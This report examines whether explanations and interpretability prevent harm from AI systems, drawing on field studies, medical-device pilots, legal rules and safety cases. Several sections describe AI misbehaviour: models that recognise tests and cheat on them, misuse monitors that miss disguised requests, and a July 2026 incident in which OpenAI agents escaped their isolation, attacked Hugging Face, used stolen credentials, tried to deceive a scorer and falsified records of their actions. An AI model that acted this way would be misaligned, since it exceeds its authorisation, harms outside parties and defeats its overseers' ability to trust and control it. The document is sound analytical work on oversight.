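In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. When these organisations used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers looking for faults in their own models. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

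Later surveys suggest that explanation methods have become common, at least in finance. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms. About four-fifths of those that used AI said they applied some explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. Yet 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, probably in part because many buy models from outside suppliers, while 34 per cent said they understood it completely. In a McKinsey survey the same year, 40 per cent of respondents called explainability a key risk of generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce that risk.

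These figures measure use, and a firm could compute Shapley values for every model it owns without ever acting on one.

### Field studies in business

The closest thing to the missing trial is a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported by Timothy DeStefano and colleagues in 2022. Employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop, using recommendations from either a readable model or an unreadable one of similar accuracy. When they felt uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable model and made better decisions with it than with the readable one.

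Follow-up research at the company suggested that this happened because employees who could see how the readable model worked thought they could tell where it had gone wrong, and overruled it too confidently. Employees could not second-guess the other model in this way, and trusted it partly because colleagues had helped develop it.

This is good evidence that readability can make people use sound advice less well. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the same readiness to overrule a model could be valuable when its advice is bad. The employees also had less reason to be careful than someone prescribing a drug, because a mistake would only leave a shop poorly stocked.

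Explanations did better in a semiconductor factory, where the readers were engineers with time to investigate. Julian Senoner and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the yield of a transistor chip (the share of chips that worked) from measurements taken during production. They used the measurements' SHAP values to rank the production processes. The manufacturer then tested changes to the processes that seemed to matter most in an experiment on the production line. Yield loss fell by 21.7 per cent compared with the average in the researchers' data. A failure rate of 10 per cent, for example, would fall to about 7.8 per cent. A later rollout also improved yields.

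The comparison with an average makes this closer to a before-and-after study than to a randomised trial. It tested the changes to the factory, but no second team chose changes without SHAP for comparison. Senoner and colleagues report, however, that traditional quality control methods could miss important causes. The study's greatest strength is that the engineers treated the explanation as a lead and then tested it on real chips. If SHAP had credited the wrong process, the yield would probably not have improved.

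### The AI Airlock

Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), ran a pilot called the AI Airlock from May 2024 to March 2025, in which companies tested AI products with help from the regulator and the health service. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), even the products tested in hospitals did not influence decisions about patients. The pilot therefore could not measure whether explanations prevented harm, but the report is an unusually open account of how companies try to provide explanations.

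OncoFlow, one of the four products that completed the pilot, prepares information for meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. It extracts facts from medical reports and matches each patient to treatment guidelines. Its developers expected simple rule-based programs to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. They had 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients from a London hospital trust. The rule-based program could extract dates and numbers but performed poorly on anything more complicated, while the best language-model version reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

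The developers then applied SHAP and LIME. SHAP ranked the cancer's spread to distant parts of the body and HER2 status, a tumour property that affects the choice of drugs, as the most influential facts. The ranking is plausible because an oncologist would expect both to matter, but MHRA describes no test of whether it was faithful. MHRA also reports that asking the language model to write out its reasoning made the sources of errors easier to trace.

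The team also surveyed 16 clinicians. Three-quarters said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. The survey measured preferences, and the intensive-care doctors in the eye-tracking experiment had also rated explanations highly even though they didn't look at them much. Nobody tested whether the clinicians caught more of OncoFlow's mistakes when they saw its explanations.

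MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a March 2025 meeting that used OncoFlow as an example. It lists three problems that MHRA had identified in earlier work: explanation methods often add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model works, many explanations are unclear or lack detail, and people wrongly believe that readable models must be less accurate. The readable version of OncoFlow was not good enough to use, which counts against the third point as a general rule. Participants worried that too much explanation could overwhelm users and too little could lead to blind trust.

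The pilot's most concrete safety finding came from monitoring how an AI system was used, not from explaining its model. Newton's Tree, another participant, makes a dashboard called FAMOS that tracks the quality of an AI system's input data, changes in its outputs, and how often staff agree with it. In a test with 180 reports at two hospitals, the dashboard helped identify a pattern of overreliance at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience all contributed. High agreement can also mean that the AI is usually right, so someone still has to investigate the cause. MHRA notes that there is no established way to decide what level of agreement should trigger an investigation.

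A third product, SmartGuideline, answers medical questions using passages retrieved from official guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, it produced no invented statements, while a baseline model produced 23. With a sample of that size, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent. Doctors can check an answer against its source passage, and Fok and Weld think explanations that allow such checking are the most useful. However, the improvement in this test came from the retrieval, not from anyone checking the answers. SmartGuideline also left out relevant information more often than the baseline.

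The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announced the results of a second phase, which ran until March 2026 and covered seven more technologies, including software that writes clinical notes.

### Would an explanation have exposed the Epic sepsis model?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people who had not built the model. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays.

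| | Model gave an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues needed only the model's scores and the patients' records to find this out.

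An explanation might have exposed part of the problem earlier. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A doctor reviewing the inputs could have objected for the same reason the pneumonia team objected to the asthma rule. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a warning that depends on the order may only repeat what they already suspect.

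Later work at Michigan supports this concern. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model had an AUC of 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, when they used only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, so the model was performing best after staff had begun to act.

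Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so anyone with its weights and other details could have seen the antibiotic input without SHAP or a saliency map. Hospitals could not read the model because Epic kept those details private. Publishing them would probably have led people to question the antibiotic input before many hospitals had installed the model.

The weights of Epic's sepsis model alone would not have shown a reader that it would miss two-thirds of cases at Michigan, because a model can use a doubtful input and still detect most cases. A hospital that ran the model on its own past patients would have found how many cases it missed. According to STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 to depend less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

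Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes that hospitals also monitor a model's explanations after installation, and investigate if it begins to rely on different features from those clinicians approved. This could warn a hospital of trouble before it knows its patients' outcomes. But Gigiu's worked example is a simulated sepsis model, so it illustrates the procedure without testing it. The check would also have missed the fault in Epic's model, which was present from the start.

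### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports using its interpretability research to help assess new models before release, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the analysis.

So far, developers have mainly used explanations to check whether good test results are genuine. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, but Anthropic did not consider the increase large enough to change its overall assessment.

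In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was doing suspiciously well on tests that gave it an opportunity to cheat. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers ran a probe for awareness of being tested during each experiment, and that the probe indicated awareness between 8 and 17 per cent of the time.

Knowing how often a model is aware of being tested helps to bound how misleading the test might be. Suppose a model cheats in 6 per cent of the runs in which it is unaware of the test, and never when it is aware. If it is aware in 17 per cent of runs, the test will measure a cheating rate of about 5 per cent (0.83 × 6) instead of 6, a fairly small error. The error would be much larger if awareness were concentrated in the scenarios where the model would otherwise cheat most. The calculation also assumes that the probe detects awareness reliably, which is hard to confirm independently.

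Anthropic weighs such results alongside many tests of behaviour and ability, so it is unclear how much they affect release decisions. There appears to be no published case of the company delaying or cancelling a release mainly because of what it found inside a model.

### Probes as misuse monitors

Probes affect a commercial product more directly when a company uses them to decide which requests to block. The two most detailed accounts of this use come from the companies that built the systems.

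*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with using a language model to read and classify each request, which takes more compute. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

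| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Missed harmful requests* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

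The simple probe failed on very long prompts, a case of distribution shift. The researchers had trained it on short prompts, and it averaged its scores over the whole text, which could be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The selected probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so it works on long prompts even though it was also trained only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

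The selected probe is about as good as the language model on short prompts, better on long ones and worse on conversations. Neither is good at detecting deliberately disguised requests. In one such test, the probe missed 42 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. The researchers also combined the two, with the probe handling clear cases and passing uncertain ones to the language model. The combination had lower error than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. In measuring error, the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. A company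 more worried about missed attacks might choose a different weighting.

Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini, but the published rates come from test sets and not from live traffic.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to look for requests related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reported that the system refused an additional 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, or about 19, and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a language-model classifier.

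Anthropic tested the new system in shadow deployment, running it on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 in a million at the earlier rate. It also needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version, which used about 50 per cent more than the original. On these figures, the new system would add roughly 1 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40 = 0.9).

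The flag rate does not measure how many flags were mistaken or how many harmful requests got through. Anthropic estimated the system's resistance to attack separately, by paying people to try to defeat it. In more than 1,700 hours, none of them found one method that got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Only Anthropic has reported this result.

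Both accounts support the claim that looking inside a model is worth the money, but only for detecting a known kind of misuse. A probe can come close to the accuracy of a separate language model at a tiny fraction of the cost, so a company can afford to monitor every request. However, neither system explains its decisions. A probe produces only a score, so someone who wants to know why it flagged a request has to read the request.

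### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests that led to the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

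METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents wrote while they did this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the unedited chains of thought.

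The agents' reasoning helped establish why they acted as they did. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were stealing the answers to the benchmark. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work. This interest was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

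The transcripts also showed that much of the activity was based on a mistaken belief. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be completed in the intended way. Many of the agents had such tasks and had worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer because they thought it would read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI was not running any such check. Investigators would have struggled to discover this explanation from the agents' actions, and it suggests specific repairs, such as removing the impossible tasks.

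The agents understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but very rarely limited what they did as a result. One agent refused to take part. Another decided not to interfere with Hugging Face's running machines but continued to use stolen credentials.

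In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could have missed subtler ones. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

Reading the transcripts was a bigger problem. Many were millions of tokens long, so METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out.

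None of this written reasoning prevented the attack. As early as 26 June, an agent noted in its chain of thought that other agents were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage. It paused some evaluations, replaced the system and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

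They gained access to files on a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. Over about the next 20 hours, hundreds of agents joined in, and they reached private databases and code. A large group, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

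METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its account doesn't establish whether a monitor missed the warnings in the reasoning or nothing was monitoring it at the time. METR does think the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on.

Cost may be one obstacle to reading every transcript as it is produced. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. A monitor that checked each transcript for one simple thing would be far cheaper, and in this case checking whether the agent had written that it was exceeding its instructions might have been enough.

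## What laws and safety cases ask of explanations

Laws in Europe and the United States require some organisations to give explanations, although no published trial has shown that explanations prevent harm in use. The main aim of these laws is to let people contest decisions, not to prevent accidents. Engineers separately use safety cases, in which an explanation can count as evidence that a system is safe enough.

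### Contesting a decision and preventing harm

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant a loan and tells her that its model counted two missed payments against her. That explanation is enough for her to discover that one of them belongs to another customer with the same name. The bank corrects the record, runs the model again and grants the loan.

Now suppose that the same model was trained on borrowers from years of low interest rates, and underestimates how many people will default when rates rise. Out of 1,000 applicants, it refuses 300 and approves 700. The 300 receive letters, which may all be accurate, but the people this fault puts at risk are among the 700, who get no letter and have no reason to ask for one. To find the fault, the bank would have to test the model on years with high rates or examine how it treats loans whose repayments can rise, and neither requires explaining anything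 to applicants.

The legal and safety purposes of explanations overlap. If a bank's letter cites a customer's income when the model relied on her postcode, she will contest the wrong thing, so she needs a faithful explanation as much as an engineer does. If someone counts the complaints, a hundred about the same kind of missed payment could also lead the bank to a fault in its records.

### What the law requires

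The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and US lending rules already apply.

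| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer informs the organisation that uses the system | Instructions on accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret and explain outputs | The instructions must be "correct", but the article sets no test for explanations of single outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer equips the people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs "correctly" |
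| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system informs a person whom a decision harms | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Not expressly; the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data informs the person concerned | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | Largely, since a 2025 court ruling |
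| Regulation B (United States) | The lender informs an applicant it refuses | The specific, principal reasons | Yes, for the reasons listed |

Article 14 is the provision most directly about harm, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It relies on overseers who can interpret an output and reject a bad one. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on machines. In the experiments with clinicians, however, people who had explanations still followed a good deal of bad advice. A developer could supply everything the article lists without showing that overseers catch more errors.

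Article 86 is meant to help people contest decisions, and the Act's preamble states that the explanation should give them a basis for exercising their rights. A bank might try to comply by writing that it based its decision mainly on an automated score and that the applicant's score was low, without explaining the score itself. Courts have not yet settled how much "main elements" covers. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so its scope depends heavily on how courts read the GDPR.

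The leading case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

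The words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the computation. But a true counterfactual about one customer is very weak evidence that the scoring works for everyone else. The judges were protecting the customer's ability to check her data and contest the decision, and they did not require Dun & Bradstreet to show that its scores were reliable.

American lenders face the most explicit wording. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". This affects the choice of explanation method. In the earlier loan example, one version of SHAP gave a missed payment a share of 0.125 even though the model used only debts,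 so a lender that relied on that version could name a factor its model never scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons, and that those who used post hoc explanations had to be able to validate them.

The commentary requires less detail. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to list "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant. A notice with so little detail would not have revealed the asthma fault in the pneumonia model.

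### How a safety case works

A safety case is written for whoever decides whether a system may be used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also makes the scope explicit, because a case for one use may not hold for another.

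The argument is the part that people most easily leave out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a rule that gets from what is known or assumed to the claim. Suppose a company wants to let a language-model agent work on its code, and claims that the agent will take an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 1,000. It divides this into two smaller claims:

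- *Claim A: the agent meets the limit in tests.* The evidence is 10,000 test tasks without a single unauthorised action. This supports 95 per cent confidence that the rate under test is below about three in 10,000.
- *Claim B: the agent behaves in use as it does in tests.* The evidence comes from interpretability. The company finds the model's internal representation of being tested, suppresses it and repeats the 10,000 tasks, again without an unauthorised action.

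The argument is that if the agent meets the limit in tests and behaves the same way in use, it will meet the limit in use.

Suppose a researcher shows that the suppression did not work, because the model can also recognise tests in another way. The company has to withdraw the evidence for claim B. Claim A still stands, since the first 10,000 runs happened as recorded, but it is no longer evidence of how the agent behaves in use. If the agent recognised 98 per cent of the tests and behaved well whenever it did, only 200 runs would be informative, and 200 clean runs are compatible with a rate of about 1.5 per cent, fifteen times the limit.

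The company could look for other evidence for claim B, for instance by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in closely supervised real work. It could also remove the agent's access to anything it might damage, and make a different safety case that does not depend on the agent behaving well. Interpretability evidence is most useful when neither option is practical. Anthropic has published sketches of parts of a safety case for a hypothetical model of this kind, whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring.

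Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case is harder to make for an AI system than for an aircraft or nuclear plant. Engineers traditionally design a system to a specification and analyse how each component could fail, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody may ever have certified those either. The supplier may also update the model, and the user cannot control when or how. If that happened to the coding agent, all 20,000 runs would be evidence about a model the company no longer used.

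### Giving explanations a defined place

Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli proposed a reusable argument for interpretability in 2020. Its top claim is that a machine-learning system is sufficiently interpretable for its intended use. To support this, developers must show that they chose a suitable method and format, and that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting. Evidence that a heat map helps an engineer before release would therefore not support a claim that it helps a doctor who has two minutes to decide. The argument is meant to form part of a wider safety case, and a system could satisfy it and still be dangerous for other reasons.

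In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from operational explanations for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how a system produces its results. An explanation that only satisfies its reader would not meet this definition, because it must also be reliable. The guidance is for companies preparing to seek approval and did not itself create binding rules.

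Gigiu proposes adding explanations to documents that clinical safety standards already require in England's National Health Service. Manufacturers and hospitals must write a clinical safety case and keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what they have done about it. The standards do not define what evidence of interpretability should look like. Gigiu's framework includes explanations at five points: when identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks and monitoring the model after release.

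His simulated sepsis model shows what this would involve. SHAP values suggested that the model relied too much on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. This went into the hazard log as a risk that the model would miss unusual cases. After retraining, LIME explanations of individual predictions matched what doctors would expect.

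The first step is useful because it gives the team something to test. The second is weaker because agreement with doctors' expectations shows only that an explanation is plausible. Gigiu partly allows for this by calling such evidence "corroborative rather than conclusive" and asking teams to report how stable their explanations are. His proposal is one independent researcher's work, not NHS policy, and nobody has tested it in a live service.

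OpenAI's proposal concerns a much earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, listed safety cases among the processes the company had since introduced.

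The September guidelines use the chain of thought as evidence and include measures to protect it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically and alert someone on call. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate safety case for using the model inside or outside the company.

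### Paperwork, false comfort and records

Safety cases can fail even in an industry that has used them for years. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot-air duct. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with three decades of service was safe, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm it.

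Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar in AI. He criticises proposals to make companies halt development if outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval". He also objects that checks at deployment come too late and miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this last objection because they apply during training, but they don't provide a theory of how to make a compelling safety case for such a model.

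Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, and that they miss risks if they draw it too tightly. For example, a safety case that treated each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face as an isolated system would have left out the messages through which they worked together. A complete explanation of any one agent would not have corrected that mistake.

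A list of safeguards does not necessarily make an argument that a system is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines as far better than existing practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not decide alone.

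Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives other people something to check. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party examine each case, and that a registry shared across agencies keep the approved versions so that oversight organisations can trace changes. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which would let investigators compare a developer's claims with what its agents wrote and did. Even the Nimrod case gives this reply some support, because the documents let Haddon-Cave show where the reasoning had failed. He recommended making safety cases shorter and more accessible instead of abolishing them.

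However, that check came after 14 people had died. A record can prevent harm only if an outsider reads it while there is still time to stop the system and has the authority to stop it. The claim also has to be precise enough to be shown false. An auditor could refute the claim that the coding agent takes at most one unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks, but would struggle to refute a statement that a model's reasoning agrees with clinical expectations.
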